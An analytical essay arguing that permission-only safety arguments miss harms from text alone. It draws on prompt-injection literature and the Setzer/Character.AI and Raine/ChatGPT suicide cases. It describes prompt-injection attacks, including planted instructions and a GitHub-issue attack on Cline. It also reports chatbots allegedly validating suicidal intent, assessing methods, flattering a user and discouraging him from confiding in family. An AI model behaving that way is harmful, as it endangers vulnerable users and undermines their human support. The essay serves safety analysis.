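# Harms from text-only chatbots and what they show about safety arguments based on permissions

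## What a permission-only safety argument claims

A permission-only safety argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because of what it can and cannot access. It includes no claim about how the model inside the system behaves. Engineers use this reasoning mostly for AI agents, which are language models (programs that produce text in response to text) connected to email accounts, databases, payment services and other software. It is also easy to apply to a chatbot with no such connections.

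Suppose a company offers a school a homework assistant that answers pupils' typed questions in text. It can't browse the web, send email, open files or run code. When the school's reviewer asks for evidence about the answers, the company replies that the school needs no further safety evidence, because a program that can only reply in text has no means of hurting anyone. This is a good answer if the school is worried about its pupil records, which the assistant can't access, but it doesn't address the risk that a pupil will act on a bad answer.

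### Safety cases, losses, hazards and defeaters

The reviewer wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK already use the method. The paper's proposal for advanced AI covers only catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A school needs the wider definition above, because it would count a single injured pupil as a failure.

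A safety case splits a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a case about cyber misuse to examine how confident one must be in the parts to be confident in the whole. For a fragment with seven necessary and independent components, 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion required 99.3 per cent confidence in every component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). A permission-only argument has an advantage here because it has very few components, so each one can be less certain for the same confidence in the conclusion.

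A loss is an outcome that the safety case has to rule out, such as a death, an injury, stolen money or leaked data. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to a loss in foreseeable circumstances. This is close to the definition in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields to find hazards in how a system's parts interact. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, quotes the STPA handbook, which defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, adds that no loss has yet happened in a hazard state. Suppose the homework assistant tells a pupil that two cleaning products are harmless to mix when they aren't. That answer is the hazard, and it leads to a loss only if the pupil has both products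 at home and mixes them.

A tool is any function through which a model does more than return text to its user, such as sending email, running code or browsing. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case, either because the step's conclusion is false or because the evidence doesn't support it. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording such doubts, gives examples that include an unsupported inference and a mismatch in scope between the evidence and the claim. The homework company's reply can be challenged for such a mismatch, because the school asked about pupils and a list of missing tools is evidence about tools.

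### The argument in three steps

Written out, the company's argument runs as follows.

1. The system affects the world only through its permissions.
2. No use of those permissions can produce any of the listed losses.
3. So the listed losses cannot occur, however the model behaves.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. Its last clause makes the argument appealing, because nobody can fully predict what a language model will write, and the argument lets a reviewer ignore that problem.

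The homework assistant's list of permissions is empty, so it is trivially true that no use of them causes a loss. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the system affects the world only through its permissions. That claim relies on an assumption the company never states, that showing text to a person is not an effect. Without this assumption the claim is plainly false, because all the assistant does is write to pupils, and writing to pupils isn't on the list.

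The company might concede this and add "writes to the pupil" to the permissions. It would then have to show that nothing the assistant could write would lead to a listed loss. It could probably do this if the assistant could only send twenty approved sentences, since a teacher could read them all. But a language model isn't limited to a fixed list, so the company would need evidence about what the model tends to write, or about a filter that catches the bad answers. The argument would then depend on behaviour, which the company had hoped to leave out.

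Something close to the unstated step appears in the technical literature, usually where a paper defines its scope. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a paper on reducing the tools an agent can see, describes tools as what lets models "move beyond text generation to act in the world". *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for controlling agents, distinguishes agents from conventional chatbots on the ground that agents "can produce side effects". NIST, the US standards agency, made the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked about systems that make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and set aside practices for chatbots that don't act autonomously. Read literally, NIST's phrase would cover a false belief about cleaning products that a pupil picks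 up from a chatbot, but NIST evidently had files, accounts and machinery in mind. These sentences are fine as descriptions of what a paper or consultation covers, and become a problem only when someone uses them as premises about chatbots.

The three steps can support either of two claims, depending on which losses are listed. The broad claim is that a system with suitably restricted permissions cannot cause serious harm of any kind. The limited claim is that restricted permissions prevent the harms that would need those permissions. The limited claim is close to true by definition (an agent with no way to send email can't send your email to a thief), but it is still useful because many harms do need permissions. It is easily mistaken for the broad claim when every loss on the list needs a tool. Clymer and colleagues relay a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that safety arguments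 often omit important threat models and that evaluators may not notice the gap.

### Why engineers enforce limits outside the model

The main reason is prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email, a web page or another text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers have tried to train models to refuse such instructions and have built filters to catch them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a test of twelve published defences by fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks over many attempts, the rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences, and the lowest rate for the automated attacks against any defence was 71 per cent.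 In a separate contest, 500 human participants together defeated every defence.

Attacks of this kind have also reached real systems. In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) relays Adnan Khan's account of an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attack began with a prompt injection in the title of an issue on Cline's GitHub page and led to compromised production releases.

If the model can't reliably refuse, the natural response is to make refusal unnecessary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* gives a good example: an agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need functions for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If the agent has those functions while it reads an attacker's message, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing the attacker's instructions. Without those functions, the agent can't send mail even if the attacker persuades the model to try.

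Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published in October of that year, turns this into a rule of thumb. Meta lists three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these within a session. An agent that needs all three has to have human supervision or some other reliable check.

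Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary email assistant. An attacker sends a spam email that instructs it to gather the user's private messages and forward them to him. The attack works because Email-Bot reads mail from strangers (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send new mail (C). Removing any one of the three stops the attack, even if the model doesn't detect it. If Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches it. If it runs in a test environment with no real data, there are no private messages to steal. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to approve each draft, the messages don't reach the attacker.

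OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, makes a similar diagnosis in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, tracing damaging actions by a model to three root causes. Excessive functionality means that the agent has functions its task doesn't need, such as a document reader that can also delete. Excessive permissions means that the functions have more access than they should, as when a tool that only reads a database logs in with an account that can also write to it. Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without anyone confirming them. OWASP also uses a mail assistant as its example, and offers one remedy for each cause: an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, and a user who must press "send" personally. It recommends that the downstream system, such as the mail server or the database, decide whether an action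 is allowed, instead of relying on the model to decide. These measures are meant to hold "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". This is almost the same claim as the third step of the argument, except that OWASP applies it to damaging actions and the homework company applies it to everything.

Both rules of thumb leave open which actions are dangerous in a particular product. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, try to derive the answer using STPA. The developer lists the people the agent affects, asks what each of them values, turns each value into a potential loss, and works out which of the agent's behaviours could cause it. Those behaviours become requirements, then precise rules about which data may flow into which tool and in what order the agent may call its tools. A program outside the agent intercepts every tool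 call and checks it against the rules before it runs.

Doshi and colleagues' worked example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in the email explaining the change to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the agent did what its user asked. To prevent this, they propose a rule that hides event details from anyone who isn't attending and forbids emails containing data the recipient isn't allowed to see. A second rule requires an email to every attendee after each change. Depending on the rule, the checking program blocks a tool call, requires one, allows it, or asks the user to confirm.

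Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a language for formal models of software. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences of steps in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules in force, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a strong kind of result, but it covers only executions up to a fixed length in a model of the framework. They leave the program that would intercept real tool calls to future work. That program would depend on somebody labelling data and tools correctly, for example by marking a meeting title as private or a tool as one that writes to the outside.

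Governments have adopted the same preference. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tells organisations to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to prefer limits that follow fixed logic over limits that depend on a model's judgement. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the call rather than only instruct the agent not to make it. The framework includes companies' accounts of their own practice, and one of these is a strong example of the limited claim. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, runs a payroll agent that never receives salaries, identity numbers or bank details. A sealed hardware environment holds this data and the agent sees only reference codes, so even an attacker who completely took over the agent couldn't extract the data from it.

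I would not want to be the engineer arguing against any of this.

Clymer and colleagues point out that tests of a model's behaviour can miss rare inputs that make a system misbehave badly, and that with enough users those inputs turn up anyway. No input, however rare, can make a system use a permission it doesn't have. The restriction also still applies when the model changes, so a company can install next year's version without making a new safety argument.

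### What the proponents leave out

The developers of these methods are mostly careful about their scope. Meta states that satisfying the Rule of Two is not sufficient protection against attacker uplift (the help a model gives to someone planning an attack), spam, hallucinations or an agent's ordinary mistakes. The rule also doesn't cover what Meta calls lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response. But how serious a false reply is surely depends on who reads it and what they do next. The homework assistant has at most property A, from the text pupils paste into it, so it easily satisfies the Rule of Two, but the school can't conclude anything about its answers from that.

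The other proponents limit their claims in similar ways. OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk. *Agentao* states that it aims only to reduce the authority of the path by which a model acts, not to solve all the safety problems of language models. IMDA prefers fixed rules, but says that safeguards that themselves use a model can be the most effective where a risk is hard to define in advance, and gives the detection of harmful content as an example. It also says that some risk always remains after an organisation has set its limits.

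Doshi and colleagues confine their method to agents with one narrow task, because it is difficult to state the safety requirements of a general-purpose agent precisely. This excludes chatbots that will talk about anything. In their introduction, they list "instructing people to take actions" among the risks of agents that act on untrusted data, but the rules they develop govern tool calls and the data that flows into them.

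Few authors defend the broad claim in print. It arises mostly when someone reads a limited result as a general one. Researchers who classify agent failures reject it more or less in passing. *AgentDoG* (2026), for example, lists step-by-step instructions for dangerous activities and text that promotes self-harm as failures in their own right, and counts psychological harm among the results.

The original diagram of Meta's rule showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled each overlap of two as "safe". Willison liked the rule a great deal but objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much. Meta still replaced "safe", the word a hurried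 reader would remember, with "lower risk", but did not change the rule.

Review procedures can also lead an organisation to treat permissions as the only measure of risk. IMDA's framework describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, with a lightweight review for the lower levels and closer scrutiny for the higher ones. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time, and MSD considers human oversight and data as well as permissions. But an organisation that copied the idea and sorted by permissions alone would give the homework assistant only a lightweight review, without anyone having claimed that text is harmless.

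There is one serious defence of the broad claim, which is that a person always stands between the text and the injury. The pupil reads the answer, thinks about it and decides what to do. Meta and OWASP both accept human approval as a control, so why shouldn't the company count the pupil? The trouble is that the two people are in very different positions. Someone who approves Email-Bot's draft knows what she wanted to say and can compare. A pupil who asks whether two products are safe to mix is asking because he doesn't know. And the proponents don't fully trust human approval even in the easier situation. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, Doshi and colleagues cite the habituation that sets in after too many requests, and IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable so far. A company that wants to count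 the reader as a safeguard therefore needs evidence about how readers respond to what the model writes. (Whether the reader is also to blame for the result is a different question, and a safety case doesn't settle it.)

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of safety argument. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions. A control argument is that the measures around the system prevent it from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't, and a deference argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. A permission-only argument is a control argument without support from the other three types. People who say that a chatbot "can't do anything" can sound as if they are making an inability argument, but they are describing the chatbot's surroundings, not the model's capabilities.

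### Questions to ask of each case

Cases of suicide, violence, poisoning, deception and fraud involving chatbots test this argument. They differ considerably in what the product could do and how well the facts are established, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

1. What could the system do besides write? A product may have had memory, browsing or other functions, and the answer has to concern the version that the person actually used.
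2. Did any of that carry the harm? If no tool call plays a part in the chain from the chatbot's words to the injury or loss, the chain is a text-only harm path, whatever tools the product had.
3. Who documented it? A court's finding, a company's own report and a controlled experiment deserve different degrees of trust. A statement in a legal complaint that no court has yet tested is an allegation.
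4. Which step fails? If words alone carried the harm, the false step is the claim that the system affects the world only through its permissions. If a tool carried it, someone misjudged what the permissions allowed, and tighter ones might have prevented the loss, which is what the limited claim would lead one to expect.

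## A companion chatbot and the death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had been talking for ten months to characters on Character.AI, an app in which a language model plays fictional people, celebrities and personas that users design. The app is a companion chatbot, meaning it acts as a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first lawsuits over harm to a young person from a chatbot. The case is a good test of the homework company's argument because the app could do little besides talk.

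### What the app could do

The fullest public description of the app is in Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). A user picked a character, or made one by filling in a name, a greeting and a description, and then typed messages to it. Apart from the greeting, the model wrote everything the character said. Users could also invent a persona for themselves, and Setzer had several, with names in the style of *Game of Thrones*. A subscription of $9.99 a month bought faster replies and some exclusive content. Nothing in this description lets a character browse the web, send an email, run code or contact anyone outside the chat. (It couldn't have alerted a parent either.)

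It is less clear whether voice and memory count as tools. The company began giving characters a spoken voice in about November 2023, first for subscribers. Garcia alleges that her son used this feature, inferring this from emails about it that the company sent him in January 2024. The company added two-way calls only after his death. The conversations quoted in the court record are written, and a voice that reads out a reply still reaches only the user, though a strict reader might call it a tool because sound is more than text. Garcia also alleges that one character seemed to remember her son, and she later told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that chatbots' memory captures a psychiatric profile of children. Memory of this kind affects the model's replies but doesn't give it any way to act outside the conversation.

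### From role-play to the last exchange

The best evidence of what happened is the messages that Garcia's lawyers recovered from her son's accounts. Users could edit a character's replies, which the app then marked as edited. The lawyers found that mark in some of the conversations and couldn't see the original wording, but they believe the unmarked screenshots in the complaint are unaltered. Most of the rest of the account is allegation. The company's public statements don't confirm any of the events. A spokesperson offered condolences and declined to discuss the lawsuit, as the ABA Journal reported in *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*.

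Garcia alleges that the role-play began in April 2023, just after her son turned 14. In the messages, he talks mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. Several exchanges are romantic or sexual. Garcia also alleges that he mentioned his age in the chats.

The evidence of attachment comes from the messages and his journal. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) quotes an exchange in which the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. In his journal he wrote that he couldn't go a single day without the character, and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. The journal is good evidence of what he felt, although his mother's lawyers chose the passages. They also allege that he paid for the subscription with a card he normally used for snacks at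 school.

The account of his withdrawal from family and school comes only from allegations in Garcia's complaint. According to the complaint, by May or June 2023 he was spending much more time alone in his bedroom, and he left the school basketball team. He was late for school six times because he couldn't wake up. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times that November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and recommended less social media. This sequence fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit if he was becoming ill and turned to the app because of it. The gap of a month or two between his first chat and his first symptoms isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

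Setzer disclosed suicidal thoughts in his messages. The Daenerys character asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed a doubt, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. Garcia alleges that the character also kept returning to the subject. But in another exchange, which the court quoted, Setzer promises the character not to hurt himself, "just for you", and says that he will keep living. The company could fairly cite this as a sign that the role-play sometimes held him back. It is also evidence against the view that text has no effects, because it suggests that the character's words mattered to him, whether they encouraged or discouraged suicide.

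On 23 February 2024, Setzer's parents took away his phone after trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he would do anything to be with the character again. Five days later he found the phone. The message log shows that he promised the character he would come home, and it asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, the character replied, "please do my sweet king". He fatally injured himself moments later and died in hospital about an hour afterwards. According to the complaint, the police report also records this conversation as his last act.

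None of those final messages mentions death. Someone who saw only the last four lines might think a couple was making plans for the evening, and a filter for dangerous words would have let them all through. They were dangerous because of the earlier conversation, in which he had talked about suicide and described getting back to the character as leaving a cruel world. A test of single replies would probably miss this, so the company would have needed evidence about how its characters behaved over months with a user who was getting worse.

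### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. It argued mainly that the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects freedom of speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. The company said that a character's words are expression, that users have a right to receive them, and that the listener is the one who acts. Courthouse News quoted its argument that "[t]he medium makes no difference".

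The company's argument has considerable merit. American courts had already rejected a product claim by a mother who said that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and had refused to apply strict product liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons*. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the case law behind the company's motion as a mountain. If the death of one reader could make a publisher liable, publishers would have to write for the most fragile person who might pick up the book. Role-play on Character.AI also looks very much like fiction, and a fiction writer is presumably allowed to create a queen who asks her lover to come home. Setzer chose the character, gave himself a part and wrote half the dialogue.

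The company also argued that it had no legal duty to prevent the suicide. In Florida, a defendant is liable for another person's suicide only if it had such a duty, which usually comes from having custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody or control of her son. The company's argument is the legal version of the point that text injures someone only through what a person does after reading it.

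### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the others proceed. She also dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request. She agreed that the chatbot's maker could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it first had to show that the model's output was speech. In the order, she wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". In her view, the company had offered only analogies to video games and social media.

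Conway reasoned that speech expresses something. She relied on an opinion in which Justice Barrett of the Supreme Court asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice about what to remove when a platform asks an AI tool to remove hateful posts. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked similar. A novelist chooses the sentences in a novel and an editor reads them, but the model composed each reply to Setzer in response to what he had just typed.

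Conway separated the app's design from its content to decide whether it was a product. Courts don't generally treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as one when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver, who then hit him. Garcia complained about design as well as words. She alleged that the app didn't check ages, had no reporting mechanism, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and made characters seem human through stammering and a display of three dots that suggested typing. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it. She connected the design to the words in one sentence, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A trial would probably have tested that reasoning hard. None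 of the alleged defects is a tool, and an audit of the model's permissions wouldn't have found any of them.

Even without custody, Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who is in a position to control it. This test is close to how a safety engineer thinks about a hazard. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to meet it, because the company had released the app to the public and allegedly knew its dangers.

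The claim that failed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway noted that such claims in Florida typically require offensive physical contact, and that everything here had happened through a phone or another device. She added that the conduct was directed at the son, not at the mother who was suing. So in at least one area of law, words on a screen still count as a lesser kind of act.

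This ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so Conway had to assume that the plaintiff's facts were true and only decide whether they would support a claim. She said that she wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, although Courthouse News reported her as saying that large language models "are not speech". As MLex reported, she left the company to make its case with evidence later. AEI argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that she had got the question wrong. The free-speech organisation FIRE called her analysis cursory and, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), supported an early appeal.

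This dispute matters less for a safety case than for the lawsuit. The First Amendment limits when a court can make someone pay damages for the effects of words, but the free-speech defence doesn't depend on words having no effect, and plenty of protected speech does harm. If the company had won outright, the school reviewing a homework assistant would have learned nothing about whether the assistant's answers were safe.

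### A settlement without findings

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google before trial (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filing described "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims" (The Sun Daily, *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*, 2026). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

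The parties didn't publish the settlement's terms, so people outside the case don't know what the defendants paid or whether they admitted anything. No court has ruled on whether the output was speech, whether the app was defective, or whether the conversations caused Setzer's death. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement is weak evidence on any of these questions.

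### Restrictions on users

The company first changed the conversation itself. When Setzer died, the app had no pop-up referring users to a suicide prevention line. By October 2024 some users were seeing one, but a *New York Times* reporter who raised depression and self-harm on a new account did not, as Tubefilter (2024) relayed. In December the company announced a separate model for teenagers, trained to avoid sensitive or suggestive replies, and a pop-up for messages that refer to suicide or self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes how the company also restricted teenagers from editing replies to get around the filters.

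These measures may not have been enough. In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she had said she was a child (Fortune, 2025). Kentucky's attorney general alleges that characters encouraged self-harm in conversations during 2025, at least some of which were with children. Reuters noted that the circumstances of those chats were unclear (The Straits Times, October 2026).

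At the end of October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chat time, initially to two hours a day, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the ban as in force from 25 November and notes that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

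This access restriction limits people rather than tools. The characters could do as much after 25 November as before, but the company changed who could read their messages, which is worth doing only if reading them can do harm. In safety-case terms, the hazard is a character that encourages a suicidal user. The company didn't remove that hazard but tried to keep it away from one group for whom it was especially dangerous. Adults in the same state of mind can still talk to the characters.

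The restriction is also weaker than the ones engineers place on tools, which hold however the model behaves. It works only as well as the company can identify minors. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that Character.AI said it would do this with its own model and outside tools such as Persona. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports immediate questions about that process. OpenAI had announced its own age-prediction system that September, weeks after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). In both products, a permission that sounds like a fixed rule partly depends on a model's guess about the user's age, and someone has to measure how often the guess is wrong.

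It also depends on who runs the app. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

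### The step in doubt

The homework company's argument began with the claim that a system affects the world only through its permissions. An engineer who applied Meta's Rule of Two or OWASP's advice to Character.AI in February 2024 would have found no email function to remove and no database access to restrict. Turning off the voice feature would not have changed the typed messages. On the evidence in the record, everything from the role-play to the last exchange happened through text alone, and tighter permissions on the model would not have interrupted it.

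No one has proven that the chatbot's words caused Setzer's death, so the case doesn't show that the first step is false. But while Garcia had to prove her claims to win damages, in a safety case the burden of proof is on the company that wants to deploy the system. The messages are a good reason to doubt the claim that text shown to a person is not an effect. The company can't resolve that doubt by listing the tools its system lacks, because Character.AI could have produced much the same list.

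## ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for about seven months. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August, as Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) announced. Raine went to ChatGPT for help with schoolwork, which is what the homework company sells, whereas Sewell Setzer had gone to Character.AI for role-play.

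The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, which quotes Adam's chats at length. In the autumn of 2024 he asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War, Spanish verbs and California's driving rules. Late that autumn he began to write about loneliness and anxiety, and in December about suicide. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and in March and early April he told it about four suicide attempts. These are allegations, but OpenAI holds the logs and could easily show if the lawyers had altered the messages they quote.

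### Memory, image upload and search

Raine paid for a subscription and used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It had more functions than the characters Setzer talked to. A memory feature, on by default, saved details from one chat for use in later ones, and he left it on. He could upload photographs and ask for pictures, though ChatGPT refused his request for one of a public figure. ChatGPT could also search the web by then, but the complaint's account of the conversations mentions no search.

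ChatGPT's memory may well have contributed. The lawyers allege that it stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline", and that it built a psychiatric profile that kept him engaged. Without it, he would have had to explain himself again in each new chat and might have become less attached. But a chatbot with no memory can't take into account that the user is 16 and has already tried to kill himself.

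He also uploaded photographs of his injuries and, on the last night, his preparations, and ChatGPT commented on them. He could have described both in words, though the replies would probably have been less specific.

Memory and image input gave ChatGPT more information to use in its replies, but neither let it reach anything outside the conversation, and the replies went only to Raine. If the complaint is accurate, the harm came through text alone, though memory and images may have made that text more persuasive. Removing both features would have left most of the alleged exchanges possible, because they needed only typing.

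### Four ways the words may have done harm

Separating the mechanisms behind the conversations is more useful than treating them as one, because a safeguard that catches one mechanism can easily miss another. The lawyers present the conversations as the product of a single defective design.

From January 2025, ChatGPT allegedly answered Adam's questions about suicide methods in growing detail and, in their last conversation, assessed what he had prepared. A determined person could find much of this information in a library or through a search engine, but a library doesn't apply it to a particular teenager's situation at half past four in the morning. Supplying information is the easiest of the mechanisms to filter, because the danger is visible in the reply itself.

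ChatGPT also allegedly validated his intent. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it told him he didn't owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The lawyers attribute replies like this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was writing about an update it released on 25 April, two weeks after Raine died.

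The third allegation is that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making the chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". Like Setzer's last messages, that sentence would pass a word filter. It may still have been the most dangerous reply, because his family could have intervened.

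Finally, ChatGPT kept the conversation going, which the lawyers trace to OpenAI's written instructions for its models. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The lawyers attribute this rise to the change in instructions, but the timing would fit equally well if he was getting worse for other reasons.

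These changes matter for the permissions argument even if they had no effect on Raine. OpenAI could rewrite its instructions on suicide twice in a year without changing any permissions, so a safety case that listed only permissions would not have needed an update.

### Flags without intervention

OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that score messages for harmful content. According to the complaint, they scored every message and image Raine and ChatGPT exchanged and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes these figures from the original August complaint.

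Those scores did not stop any conversation. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a book. So OpenAI could already make ChatGPT refuse requests, and the lawyers allege that it chose not to do so here.

Twenty flags a week is a lot for one boy, but if he was sending 300 messages a day, it is only about one message in a hundred, and someone who sampled his chats at random could easily have read a harmless page. The photograph he sent on the last night scored zero for self-harm risk, although the months of conversation before it gave it its meaning. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could also have analysed whole conversations, and that this "would have revealed" his isolation and his planning. Their wording suggests that nobody ran such an analysis at the time.

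The right response to a flag is also unclear. Ending the chat isn't obviously safer, because a suicidal teenager at four in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a refusal can feel like one more rejection. OpenAI's instruction to stay in the conversation is therefore defensible, but it is much harder to defend staying while also answering the questions about methods and telling no one.

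### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy and said that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said Raine told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

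OpenAI also blamed Raine's conduct. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, relaying NBC News, quotes the filing as citing his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use required a parent's consent for anyone under 18 and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The family's complaint says that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, and that when Raine wrote that he would end his life that night, it gently suggested reaching out for help and then carried on. The complaint also quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The parties mainly disagree about how much those facts excuse.

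ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, or roughly once for every two times he mentioned suicide. That count can be accurate even if other replies undermined the advice, so judging ChatGPT's record also requires examining what those replies contained.

The earlier risk factors are a better argument, because they make it harder to say that Raine would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT. They don't show that the conversations made no difference, since a person already at risk may be the one most affected by what he reads. They are also of little use to OpenAI in a safety case, which has to cover the users a company can foresee. OpenAI's users were bound to include some suicidal teenagers, since the company claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, a figure cited in the plaintiffs' petition to coordinate the lawsuits.

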